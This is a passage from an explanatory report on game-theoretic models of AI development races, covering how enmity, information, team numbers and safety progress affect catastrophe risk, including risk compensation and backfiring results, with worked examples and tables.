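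Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show that a windfall clause would have a similar effect if the winner's donations went to good causes. Everyone gets some value from the donations, so the gap between winning and losing shrinks, and the teams behave as if their enmity were lower. Suppose two teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 2 pledge half the winnings and consider a donation 40% as bad as a disaster. Their effective enmity drops to about 0.31, and the risk under public information falls from 23% to 15%. If they pledge everything, effective enmity is zero and the race is completely safe. Bova and colleagues find that in this example both teams would do better under the full pledge than with no pledge, and that the more dangerous the race, the more they have to gain. The pledge applies only if every team signs it, and it works only if they all believe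 that the winner will pay, which is hard to believe if winning would give a company the power to disrupt legal proceedings.

Adding teams raises the risk when teams know nothing (unless they all remain completely safe) and when they know everything. When information is public, adding teams usually shrinks the leader's margin over the second-placed team. The effect of adding teams is more complicated when information is private, as the following risks for e = 0.5 and µ = 4 show.

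| Teams | Nobody's capability | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 3 | 0% | 3.1% | 17% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 10 | 20% | 34% | 44% |

When information is private, only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. But each team chooses a lower safety level at any given capability because it has more rivals to beat. With five teams, having a stronger winner matters more than the reduced precautions, so the race is slightly safer than with two. By ten teams, the reduced precautions matter far more.

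This is a weak argument for splitting teams up. Armstrong and colleagues think doing so would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other. They generally prefer to encourage groups to merge.

### More than one equilibrium

In the abstract of the journal version, Armstrong and colleagues say that their results point to ways of making AI safer, provided the results hold in more realistic models. Even in the original model, s = Δ/e is not the only equilibrium when capabilities are public and e is below 1.

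A losing team's safety level affects nobody, so the runner-up is free to choose any level that leaves it behind. In the earlier example, with a margin of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, suppose the runner-up takes no precautions. The leader must then lower its safety to 0.3 to win. (The scores are tied at 0.3, and ties go to the leader, a rule that Currie (2026) makes explicit in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, an unfinished draft that reuses this race.) Neither team can gain by changing its choice alone, yet the risk is 70% rather than 40%. The leader can end up at any safety level from 0.3 to 0.6 in the same way, and the original paper gives only the safest.

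That equilibrium is preferable because, in the others, the runner-up chooses a safety level so low that it would rather lose than win. With no precautions at all, for example, winning would mean certain disaster. Such a choice does the runner-up no harm as long as it is sure to lose, but it would be more careful if it had any chance of winning by accident. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states, so that a higher score raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They find exactly one equilibrium when capabilities are public, and the leader's safety approaches Δ/e as luck becomes less important. This supports the original choice of equilibrium. The result on information is less secure, since they also find that public information is worse than private only when small leads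 are highly decisive.

### Teams that differ or can change their minds

Assuming that all teams have the same enmity is mainly a convenience, but it hides whose enmity affects the leader's safety. If capabilities are public and enmities differ, the leader's safety depends on how much the teams behind it would mind losing, not on its own enmity. The runner-up is not always the team that limits the leader's safety most. A runner-up 0.4 behind in capability with an enmity of 0.5 would let the leader choose a safety level of 0.8, but a third team 0.6 behind with an enmity of 1 would force it down to 0.6. In that case, efforts to build trust should go to the more hostile team in third place.

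The assumption that teams choose only once is more serious. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that teams in a static race cannot observe one another and coordinate over time. In their own model, two firms keep developing until they decide to stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops. Observing a rival's actions can thus make restraint possible, although in the original model knowing a rival's capability often makes it harder.

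A team that discovered it was close to building something dangerous might also add precautions at that point. In the original model, a team learns only its position in the race and cannot revise its safety level later, so the model may exaggerate the harm from self-knowledge.

### Precautions that do more than slow a team down

In the score c − s, safety is purely a handicap. Miles Brundage objected to this in comments on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which describes a similar race. *Superintelligence 28* (2015), a post for an online reading group, reports that he doubted safety and capability were so separate. Customers might reward careful companies, and many researchers might care about safety for its own sake. Safety might even improve performance if the field moved towards systems that work closely with people over long periods. He thought the model was probably too simple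 to fit reality well, and was mainly useful for testing assumptions and inspiring better models.

One reader replied that policy should concentrate on cases where incentives discourage safety, since the others need no intervention. That is a fair defence of studying the race, but it doesn't show that the levels of risk in the tables are right. For example, if teams could reach a safety level of 0.3 without losing speed, even the most hostile teams would do so, and the risk could never exceed 70%. The model's conclusions are about the further precautions that would slow a team down.

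According to the same post, teams in the model take some precautions because a winner that causes a disaster gets nothing. If precautions had only drawbacks, no team would take any, with or without a race.

### A winner that alone determines the risk

The model also ignores the losers' safety. This makes sense if the first powerful AI can prevent or defeat any later one, which is the reason *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) gives for the same assumption. It makes less sense if the losers test dangerous systems during the race or keep developing AI after it.

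Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption that only the winner's safety matters by making overall safety a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. When two completely hostile states know neither their own capability nor each other's and µ = 2, the original formula gives no risk. If the winner and loser count equally, their formula for this case gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% risk (leaving luck aside).

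A comment under *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two sides choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. If a loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, then over a range of high risks the only equilibrium is for both to pause. The conclusions differ because the risks combine differently. In a weighted average, each side's carelessness partly replaces the other's. But when each new system is a separate danger, a side that builds second adds to the risk it already faces, so it has more reason to hold back.

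The danger may instead fall mainly on the developer that creates it. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which an unsafe developer may suffer a setback and lose its own winnings. A developer that takes precautions half the time runs this risk only half the time. Because developers bear most of the harm from their own risks, they have less hazard externality to ignore, though the paper acknowledges that others may suffer too.

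### When disaster is worse than defeat

When e is at its maximum of 1, a team considers a disaster no worse than losing. Armstrong and colleagues left aside values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat. It also replaces the sliding scale of safety with two policies. A state can pause, which carries no risk, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins.

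Their result depends on C, the cost of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. Their formulas give two thresholds for equally capable states that each regard losing as worthless, when there is little uncertainty about the technology (σ = 0.1 in their notation). Both states race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

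The results depend heavily on the 15% figure, since a racing state cannot choose to be somewhat safer or more reckless. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a middle option. They also keep the assumptions that each state chooses only once and that the winner alone determines the risk, and they list both as limitations. Their paper nevertheless shows that the grim results at e = 1 come in large part from treating defeat and disaster as equally bad.

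### No place for safety progress

The original model does not represent safety progress. A given safety level s always carries the same risk and slows a team by the same amount. Only the number of teams, their enmity, what they know, and µ can change from outside. The paper treats µ as largely fixed by the technology, and suggests only that researchers should favour approaches in which recklessness gains little.

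Bova and colleagues come closer by interpreting µ as the difficulty of building AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe, so a discovery that made safety easier would raise µ. Currie's draft does include the danger of each unit of AI use, and finds that making AI more dangerous can sometimes leave the racing teams better off, which would mean that making it safer can leave them worse off.

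## The original model with better safety technology added

Adding two parameters to Armstrong and colleagues' race model is enough to represent safety progress. This report's extension is not in the 2013 paper, which in effect sets both parameters to 1.

The first parameter, t, is the race cost of full precaution. A team's score becomes

c − ts

so a fully careful team gives up t units of capability. A fall in t is a fall in the safety tax.

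The second parameter, h, is the probability that a project with no precautions ends in disaster. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI succeeds with probability

q = 1 − h(1 − s)

With h = 0.8, a winner that takes no precautions has an 80% chance of causing a disaster, and a winner with s = 0.5 has a 40% chance. Lowering h makes reckless development less dangerous.

The rest of the race, including enmity (e), stays as it was.

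### The balance when teams know nobody's capability

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own, so they all choose the same safety level s. If one team then cuts its level by a small amount ε, its score rises by tε and its chance of winning rises by tε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth q − (1 − e)q = eq, so the expected gain is teqε/µ.

The cut also lowers the chance that the team's AI will succeed by hε. This matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, so the expected cost is hε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

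q = hµ/(ten)

If the formula's result is more than 1, the teams take full precautions and there is no risk. If it is less than 1 − h, they take no precautions and the risk is h. When t and h are both 1, the formula reduces to the original s = µ/(en).

The two kinds of progress have opposite effects. A team drops fewer precautions when t falls, because dropping one gains it less ground, but more when h falls, because dropping one is less dangerous.

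### Cheaper precautions

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, the formula becomes q = h/(2t), and the risk starts at 50%. If t falls to 0.8, q rises to 0.625 and the risk drops to 37.5%. If t falls to 0.5, the teams take full precautions and the risk disappears.

All of this improvement comes from the teams becoming more careful. With h = 1, a safety level of 0.5 carries a 50% risk however little precautions reduce a team's chance of winning, so the direct effect is zero and the offset share is undefined. The teams become more careful because they no longer gain by cutting corners. At t = 0.8 and s = 0.5, cutting s by 0.01 would add 0.008 to a team's chance of winning, which is worth 0.004, but the extra danger would lose it 0.005. Teams therefore gain by adding precautions until s reaches 0.625.

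If every team kept its old precautions and used the better safety technology to go faster, they would all speed up by the same amount and their order in the race would not change.

The result also holds when teams know more. Dividing every score by t leaves the order of the teams unchanged, so a race with quicker precautions is equivalent to the original race with µ/t in place of µ. Armstrong and colleagues found that in all three of their information settings, risk falls as µ rises unless the risk is already zero, so research that makes precautions quicker would have the same effect.

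Reducing the risk may take a lot of progress in safety technology, though. With five teams, the risk starts at 80% and is still 75% at t = 0.8. It reaches zero only when t falls to 0.2.

### Less dangerous recklessness

With t back at 1 and h reduced to 0.8, the risk would drop from 50% to 40% if the two teams kept s at 0.5. But at that level, a team that cuts s by 0.01 gains 0.006 from its better chance of winning and loses only 0.004 from the added danger. Both teams therefore cut until s = 0.25, where the gain and the loss are each 0.004. The risk is then 60%, higher than before the discovery.

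The teams don't stop cutting safety once they are back at 50%, because the penalty for a cut has fallen by a fifth while the ground it gains is the same as before. The balance returns only when winning is worth a fifth less, which requires the winner's AI to be a fifth less likely to succeed. So q falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

| Danger with no precautions (h) | Two teams, behaviour unchanged | Two teams, actual risk | Five teams, behaviour unchanged | Five teams, actual risk |
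|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 55% | 72% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| 2/3 | 33% | 67% | 53% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 25% | 20% | 25% |

With two teams, the risk peaks at 67% when h = 2/3. At that point neither team is taking any precautions, so the risk equals h and further safety progress reduces it. The risk returns to its original 50% only when h = 0.5, so halving the danger of reckless development would leave the race as risky as before.

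Five teams start with a safety level of 0.2, so their safety level reaches zero sooner as h falls. Their risk peaks at 83%, when h is about 0.83, and returns to its starting level of 80% at h = 0.8. Progress that lowers h from 1 to 0.5 leaves the risk in the two-team race unchanged but cuts the risk in the five-team race from 80% to 50%.

As long as the teams still have precautions to drop, the offset share in this setting is 1 divided by the initial risk, which gives 2 for the race with two teams and 1.25 for the race with five. The teams therefore undo a larger share of the direct effect when the race was safer to begin with.

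Unlike Trammell's single developer, which gained from every improvement, the two teams end up worse off. Each team's expected payoff, q/2, drops from 0.25 to 0.2 when h falls to 0.8. Both would prefer that the discovery had never happened, but once it has, neither gains by being the only one to keep its old precautions.

A race can even go from complete safety to serious danger. Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 2, so they start with full precautions and no risk. The formula now gives q = h. The risk is 20% at h = 0.8 and 50% at h = 0.5, where neither team takes any precautions. If µ is higher, h can fall further before the teams cut precautions. At µ = 3, they remain fully careful until h falls below 2/3.

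How much weight these results deserve is debatable. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* calls backfiring an "edge case" in a different race model, because backfiring there requires a particular rule for who wins and safety improvements that work at every level of performance. The extended model relies on similarly strong assumptions, since h scales down the danger at every safety level and the highest score always wins.

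### Discoveries that do both

A real discovery may well make precautions easier to take and recklessness less dangerous. An automated monitoring tool, for example, might replace some slow manual checks and also catch failures in systems that nobody had checked. As long as the teams take partial precautions, the risk in this setting depends only on the ratio of h to t.

If both h and t fall to 0.8, their ratio doesn't change and the risk stays at 50%. The risk would have fallen to 40% if behaviour hadn't changed, so the change in behaviour offsets the whole reduction. If h falls to 0.8 and t to 0.7, the risk is 43%, and most of the reduction remains. If h falls to 0.8 but t only to 0.9, the risk rises to 56%. The discovery lowers the risk only if it reduces the burden of precautions by a larger proportion than the danger of going without them.

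### A free amount of safety

Suppose instead that outsiders give every team a fixed amount of safety, a, without slowing any of them down in the race. If t and h are again 1, a winner that adds safety s of its own succeeds with probability s + a, up to a maximum of 1.

The free safety, a, doesn't change how far a team gets ahead by cutting its own safety, s, or how much danger that cut adds. Total safety in equilibrium is therefore the same as before, which for two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 is 0.5. If a = 0.2, each team lowers s from 0.5 to 0.3 and the risk stays at 50%. The teams fully offset the free safety until a reaches 0.5, when they supply none of their own. Beyond that the risk is 1 − a, so a = 0.7 reduces it to 30%.

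In this model, every precaution a team drops also raises its score, so what looks like crowding out here is the same thing as going faster. The two could be separated in a model where a team could save money on safety without spending it on speed.

### The same progress when capabilities are public

When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the runner-up, Δ. Keep t at 1, and let s be the leader's safety level and q its chance of success. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its own safety just below s − Δ, so its AI would succeed with a probability of about q − hΔ. Losing is worth (1 − e)q. The runner-up is indifferent when these are equal, which gives q = hΔ/e, or

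s = 1 − 1/h + Δ/e

The runner-up also cannot reduce its precautions below zero, so if s is no higher than Δ, the leader wins whatever the runner-up does. The leader's safety is therefore the larger of Δ and 1 − 1/h + Δ/e, with a maximum of 1.

At e = 1, the second expression is never larger than the first, so the leader's safety is always Δ and h has no effect on it. The runner-up gets nothing if its rival wins, so it would accept almost any danger to get ahead. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version of the race, the runner-up's safety level approaches (1 − e)Δ/e as luck becomes less important (provided Δ is below e), and this limit is zero when e = 1. The runner-up then has no safety left to cut in response to safety progress, and the leader has no reason to change its own level. With two teams and µ = 1, reducing h to 0.8 lowers the risk from 67% to 53%, which is the full direct effect. Free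 safety also has its full effect. Adding 0.2, which did nothing when teams knew no capabilities, lowers the risk from 67% to 47%.

With less enmity, the same progress can increase the risk. If e = 0.5 and the leader is 0.4 ahead, the leader's safety level before the discovery is 0.8 and the risk is 20%. When h falls to 0.8, the runner-up could overtake at a safety level of about 0.4, which would be worth 0.52 to it, compared with 0.42 for losing. To prevent this, the leader must lower its safety level to 0.55, which raises the risk to 36%.

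The effect depends on the leader's margin. If the leader is only 0.1 ahead, its safety drops from 0.2 to 0.1, but the risk still falls from 80% to 72% because the leader had little safety to give up. If it is 0.7 ahead, it stays completely safe. Averaged over all margins with two teams and µ = 1, the risk rises from about 42% to 45%, whereas with unchanged behaviour it would have fallen to 33%. The offset share is about 1.4. The risk returns to its starting level when h is about 0.65.

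So the progress backfires only in the friendlier race, although that race remains the safer of the two. A runner-up with e = 0.5 holds back partly because it fears the disaster, and the discovery weakens that fear. This doesn't happen at e = 1 because the runner-up was not holding back before the discovery.

These figures use the safest equilibrium, as the original paper did. If the runner-up takes no precautions even at e = 0.5, the leader's safety is again Δ. The risk then starts higher, but making recklessness less dangerous reduces it from 67% to 53%, with no offset.

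### Teams that know only their own capability

The remaining case can be solved in the same way. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, a team of capability x gains nothing from a further small cut when

q = hx(1 − s′)

where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Write A for (1 − h)/h. Teams with a capability below A take no precautions, and stronger teams choose

s = (x − A)²/(2x)

With h = 1, A is zero and the formula becomes the original s = x/2. With h = 0.8, A is 0.25, so the weakest quarter of teams take no precautions, and even a team with the highest possible capability lowers its safety from 0.5 to 0.28. The average risk rises slightly, from 67% to 69%, instead of falling to 53%.

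The next table compares the two kinds of progress for two teams with µ = 1.

| Enmity | Capabilities that teams know | Original risk | Cheaper precautions (t = 0.8) | Less dangerous recklessness (h = 0.8), behaviour unchanged | Less dangerous recklessness (h = 0.8), actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's | 50% | 37.5% | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | Only their own | 67% | 58% | 53% | 69% |
| 1 | Everyone's | 67% | 59% | 53% | 53% |
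| 0.5 | Nobody's | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.5 | Only their own | 56% | 44% | 44% | 58% |
| 0.5 | Everyone's | 42% | 35% | 33% | 45% |

Precautions that slow teams down less never raise the risk. Reducing h to 0.8 raises it in every row except the one with public capabilities and maximum enmity, but the table shows only this modest reduction. If h fell to 0.25, the risk would be at most 25% in any row, which is lower than before in all of them except the one that started at zero.

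### A neighbouring model with a full offset

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models another kind of race and reaches a different answer. Each player decides how loosely to restrain its technology, and looser restraints make the technology stronger. If any player exceeds an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, the players use their technologies to compete for a prize. The player with the loosest restraints therefore determines the risk, even if it would not have won.

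In Polborn's linear example, the probability of catastrophe is γ times the loosest level that any player chooses. A fall in γ makes the technology less dangerous, much like a fall in h. Yet in the safest equilibrium, the probability of catastrophe does not depend on γ as long as the players are still restraining themselves. Suppose two players value the prize at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and α measures how strongly extra strength helps a player win. The probability of catastrophe is then 6.7% if α is 3 and 42% if α is 30, and halving γ does not change either figure.

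The offset is complete because a player's chance of winning depends on the ratio of the players' strengths. When γ halves, all players can double their strength while keeping the same chances of winning and facing the same danger. In the 2013 model, winning depends on the difference between scores, so this cancellation doesn't occur.

Full offset also ends in Polborn's model once the players have removed every restraint. Any further fall in γ then reduces the risk. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because a player that restrains itself alone falls behind without making anyone safer. If the players start in that equilibrium, none of the safety progress is offset.

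The two models also differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. Polborn finds that risk is highest with two competitors when the prize is worth less than survival. With more competitors, one that loosens safety slightly is less likely to beat all the others, but it still dies in any catastrophe it causes. In the 2013 model, adding teams usually raises the risk.

### What the extended model leaves out

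The teams in the extended model can respond to better safety technology only by changing their precautions. Their capabilities are fixed, so unlike Trammell's developer, they cannot build a more powerful system. They also cannot develop for longer, as a firm can in Fudenberg and Koh's race. In that race, a firm whose rival's technology stays fixed stops once the proportional gain in profit from further development no longer exceeds the rate at which disaster arrives. Safety progress that lowered this rate would make the firm stop later.

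The model also simplifies the trade-off between safety and speed by assuming that each unit of precaution slows a team by the same amount and removes the same amount of danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues list this among the restrictive assumptions of their own model, and cite earlier work in which states chose more safety when the trade-off was more concave. In practice, a team would probably drop its slowest and least useful precautions first. If the remaining precautions were quick and effective, the team might stop cutting well before it had none left, and the peak in risk would be lower.

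The teams also know exactly how much h has fallen. If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 didn't notice a fall to 0.8, they would keep s at 0.5 and the risk would be 40%. If they wrongly believed that h had fallen to 0.8, they would lower s to 0.25 and the risk would be 75%.

The model also leaves out luck, but with luck added, better safety technology would still backfire when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Luck, like a higher µ, reduces how much a team can improve its chance of winning by cutting precautions. This makes the race safer overall, but q is still proportional to h while the teams take partial precautions.

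The assumption that most favours better safety technology is that the number of teams is fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a model in which states decide how much to spend and may stay out of the race. In a simple version of this, lowering t can raise the risk. Suppose entering the race reduces each team's payoff by 0.12, with e = 1 and µ = 1. At t = 1, two teams each expect 0.25 before this reduction, but a third would bring everyone's payoff down to 0.11, so it stays out. At t = 0.8, three teams can each expect 0.14, so the third enters. The risk is then 58%, compared with 50% at t = 1 and 37.5% at t = 0.8 if the third team had stayed out.

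## The safety-performance tradeoff model

In the safety-performance tradeoff model, developers respond to safety progress by building more capable systems, as Trammell's single developer does, but they also compete with rivals. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed the model in an August 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. Working with Trager, Modeling Cooperation then built a web app that lets users set the model's parameters for two scenarios and compare the results. The puzzle about the alignment breakthrough that leaves AI systems as risky as before comes from the app's announcement.

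The announcement explains the model with graphs but no equations. In May 2024, *Notes on risk compensation* still described some of the group's work as not yet public. The examples below therefore use a simpler race model than the app's, but one that reproduces the app's main result.

### The tradeoff curve

Performance can mean anything useful that a developer might give up for safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which uses the same idea, lists cost, speed and reasoning ability. For example, an AI system that reasons in a form people can read may be safer than one that doesn't, but may do worse at some tasks.

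The tradeoff curve shows the most performance a developer can achieve at each level of safety. A developer that moves along the curve towards more performance accepts a higher chance of disaster in return for a more capable system if all goes well. Modeling Cooperation compares this to an investor who accepts more risk for a higher expected return.

The app's "S-P steepness" parameter describes how quickly safety falls as performance rises. A safety insight lowers this steepness, so developers can have more safety at the same performance, or more performance at the same safety.

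### How competition uses up the gain

Suppose two developers each choose a performance level, p, from 0 to 10. A system's risk of disaster is kp, so k plays the part of the steepness. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0, so the first developer's expected payoff is

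p₁/(p₁ + p₂) × (1 − kp₁)

If each unit of performance adds 10 percentage points of risk, both developers choose a performance of 3.3 and the risk is 33%. At that point, raising performance by 1% increases a developer's chance of winning by about 0.5% but reduces its chance of avoiding disaster by the same proportion.

Now suppose an insight halves k to 5 points. If performance stayed at 3.3, the risk would fall to 17%. But 1% more performance would still increase a developer's chance of winning by 0.5%, and would now reduce its chance of avoiding disaster by only 0.2%. Both developers therefore increase performance until it reaches 6.7, when the risk is back to 33% and neither has gained on the other.

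Modeling Cooperation's answer to the puzzle is that the breakthrough worked, but every developer used it to compete. The announcement adds that this is more likely when developers ignore harm to others and no regulation restrains them.

### The performance boundary

Above some level of performance, further gains cost more than they are worth, even to a developer that ignores the danger. This level is the performance boundary in the 2022 model, and it is 10 in the example. A developer that has reached it cannot respond to safer technology by building something more capable.

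| Risk added by each unit of performance | Performance chosen | Risk if performance had stayed at 3.3 | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3.3 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 points | 6.7 | 17% | 33% |
| 3.3 points | 10 | 11% | 33% |
| 2.5 points | 10 | 8% | 25% |
| 1 point | 10 | 3% | 10% |

The risk stays the same until k has fallen by two thirds, after which every further improvement lowers it. One of the app's graphs has the same shape, with total safety flat at first and rising only once developers reach the boundary. These developers are no less safe before reaching the boundary, unlike Trammell's single developer with a ceiling, whose chance of survival first fell.

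An insight may be worth having even if it has no immediate effect on risk. Going from 10 points to 5 leaves the risk at 33%, but it brings the developers closer to the boundary. A second halving then lowers the risk to 25%, which it could not have done without the first.

The boundary may also move. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that safety research could lead to technologies that push it outwards, which the model ignores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may have done this by helping to make more advanced capabilities possible. In the last table, if k is 2.5 points and the boundary moves from 10 to 12, the risk rises from 25% to 30%. Once the boundary passes 13.3, the risk is 33% again and the developers have no reason to go further. According to the announcement, the offset from a moving boundary should be smaller than the offset when developers are far from it, but that depends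 on how far the boundary moves.

### Developers that care little about safety

A developer that ignores the risk of disaster goes straight to the performance boundary. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when developers are not safety-conscious. If they are somewhat safety-conscious and far from the boundary, small improvements may only make them more reckless.

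In the example, two developers that ignore disaster choose a performance of 10 whatever the value of k. When the insight lowers k from 10 points to 5, their risk falls from 100% to 50%, while the risk from two careful developers stays at 33%. The insight reduces only the reckless pair's risk, which is a reason to give reckless developers better safety technology. The careful pair is still safer, however, so the result is no reason to want developers to be reckless.

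Developers also have to use the safety research. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that financial incentives may lead reckless companies to reject even convincing safety research. Careful companies face the same incentives, but their leaders' values protect them to some extent. If this is right, safety research would help most with the developers least likely to adopt it.

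This objection matters less for methods that take almost no time or money to adopt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends improving the performance of safe designs, and says that some design choices may improve both safety and performance. Even a reckless company would want to make those choices, but it would be less willing to spend six months on testing, however much safer the testing made its system.

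### Helping only one developer

In the scenarios so far, both developers receive every insight, but the app also includes scenarios in which only one does. Risk falls in one where only the leader's safety improves, and in another where only the laggard's safety improves and the leader is already at the performance boundary.

The first result is easy to reproduce. Suppose each unit of performance adds 5 points of risk for the leader and 10 for the laggard. The leader chooses a performance of 5.7 and wins 60% of the time. Its system has a risk of 28%, against 38% for the laggard's, and the overall risk is 32%. If researchers halve the leader's k (its risk per unit of performance) again, the overall risk falls to 29%, because the safer developer wins more often and doesn't have to use the whole improvement to raise performance. If they halve the laggard's k instead, the two developers become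 equal and the overall risk rises to 33%.

The second result is less dependable. Suppose the leader is at the boundary with a risk of 10%, while the laggard's k is still 10 points. The laggard chooses a performance of 4.1 and has a risk of 41%, but it seldom wins, so the overall risk is 19%. Reducing the laggard's k to 2 points lowers the overall risk to 15%. The leader is already at the boundary, so it cannot respond to the stronger competition by raising its performance. But reducing the laggard's k only to 5 points raises the overall risk to 21%, because the laggard wins more often and its system is only slightly safer.

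So whom researchers help may matter as much as the insight itself, but this choice is difficult to act on. Publishing the work gives it to everyone, and sharing it only with the leader also strengthens its lead, which others may have good reasons to oppose.

### When safety progress backfires

In some of the app's scenarios, a safety improvement increases total risk. This result depends on a particular rule for who wins and on an improvement that works at every level of performance. Modeling Cooperation considers both conditions "quite restrictive" and the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

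The rule for who wins does make a large difference. In the example, a developer's chance of winning depended on the ratio of the two performances. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead use the difference between them:

chance of winning = exp(mp₁) / [exp(mp₁) + exp(mp₂)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. With two equal developers that have not reached the boundary, the chance of avoiding disaster is now

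1 − kp = 2k/m

A lower k therefore makes the race less safe. If m is 0.3, the race starts as before, with k at 10 points, performance at 3.3 and risk at 33%. The risk rises to 60% as k falls to 6 points, where the developers reach the boundary. As k falls further, the risk also falls, returning to 33% when k is 3.3 points.

Under the ratio rule, each extra unit of performance matters less as both systems become more capable. Going from 3 to 4 against a rival at 3 gives a bigger advantage than going from 9 to 10 against a rival at 9. Under the difference rule, the two gains are equally valuable, so developers have less reason to stop increasing performance.

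The announcement doesn't specify which rule causes backfiring in the app, so it may not be this one. But a difference rule is not far-fetched. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose theirs because the size of the gap between rivals seemed important in real races. They cite scientists in the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme who said the possibility of a rival catching up had encouraged them to favour performance over safety. Two of the paper's three authors, Emery-Xu and Trager, also worked on the 2022 model.

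The other condition is about which systems the improvement makes safer. The next table compares four insights in the same race, where k starts at 10 points and the boundary is at 10.

| Safety insight | Risk if performance had stayed at 3.3 | Actual risk, ratio rule | Actual risk, difference rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Halves the danger of every unit of performance | 17% | 33% | 50% |
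| Halves the danger of the first 3.3 units only | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Halves the danger up to 3.3, but fails completely in more capable systems | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Halves the danger of units above 3.3 only | 33% | 44% | 67% |

The app's remaining suggestion for reducing risk is to work on insights that do not scale with performance, and the table supports it. An insight that fails in more capable systems has its full effect under either rule, because a developer that built such systems would lose the protection. Human review might work like this, if people can check the work of present systems but not of much more capable ones. But developers would have to know that the insight fails, because if they expected it to keep working, they would build the more capable systems anyway.

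The last row is hard to reconcile with Modeling Cooperation's verdict. The insight there helps only with systems that developers have been avoiding, not those they are already building, yet it backfires under both rules. An improvement can therefore backfire without working at every level of performance, and without an unusual rule for who wins the race, as long as it makes a more dangerous system worth building.

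### A related model in which backfiring is a main result

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, three of the five researchers behind the 2022 model, reached a similar conclusion about another race in their draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In it, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a less capable version that it understands better. The more capable version has the first chance to win but carries a higher risk of a disaster that harms both states.

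In their low-enmity example, losing does 0.3 times as much harm as a disaster, and the less capable version has a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. Suppose both states also know how to build a more capable version, the second of three levels of the technology. If its risk is above about 21%, the safest equilibrium is for both to deploy the less capable version, and the overall risk of disaster is about 9%. If researchers reduce the more capable version's risk to just below 21%, both states switch to it and the overall risk jumps to about 22%. The overall risk doesn't return to 9% until the more capable version's risk falls to about 8%.

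The safety improvement applies only to the most capable version, as in the last row of the table. Stafford and colleagues also find that safety progress can still backfire after several changes to the model, including adding more states and making disasters harm only the state that causes them. When enmity is higher, safety progress starts to help sooner, because hostile states are already more willing to deploy the dangerous version. This agrees with the 2022 model's conclusion about developers that care little about safety.

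Other models also suggest that "highly unlikely" is too confident. In Trammell's model, safety improvements can backfire even when a developer has no competitors. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, low risk sustains perpetual racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model while high risk rules it out, so a safety improvement that made a high risk low could allow a race that would not otherwise have happened.

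There is also evidence on the other side. In *Safety and performance with competing managers*, which also uses a ratio rule, developers buy safety and performance separately. When safety becomes more productive, they use some of the benefit to improve performance but still end up safer. Many real safety methods may well stop working as systems become more capable, in which case developers that know this will offset less. In their summary *Information in risky technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to rely too heavily on any single model, including their own.

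The verdict is therefore reasonable for an improvement chosen at random, but much less reasonable for research on systems that developers are holding back because they are dangerous. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons. Major military powers have not fielded them, partly because they fear accidental escalation. A partial improvement might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough while substantial risks remained. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes either wait to share such work until it can reduce the danger substantially, or improve a less powerful version that states might use instead.

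## Firms that divide a budget between speed and safety

In the race models described so far, a developer can increase safety only by giving up speed or performance. But precautions also take computers, staff and money, and a firm that acquires more of these could improve safety and performance together. Its response to safety progress then depends partly on how it uses the resources that this progress saves.

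### Buying safety and performance with compute

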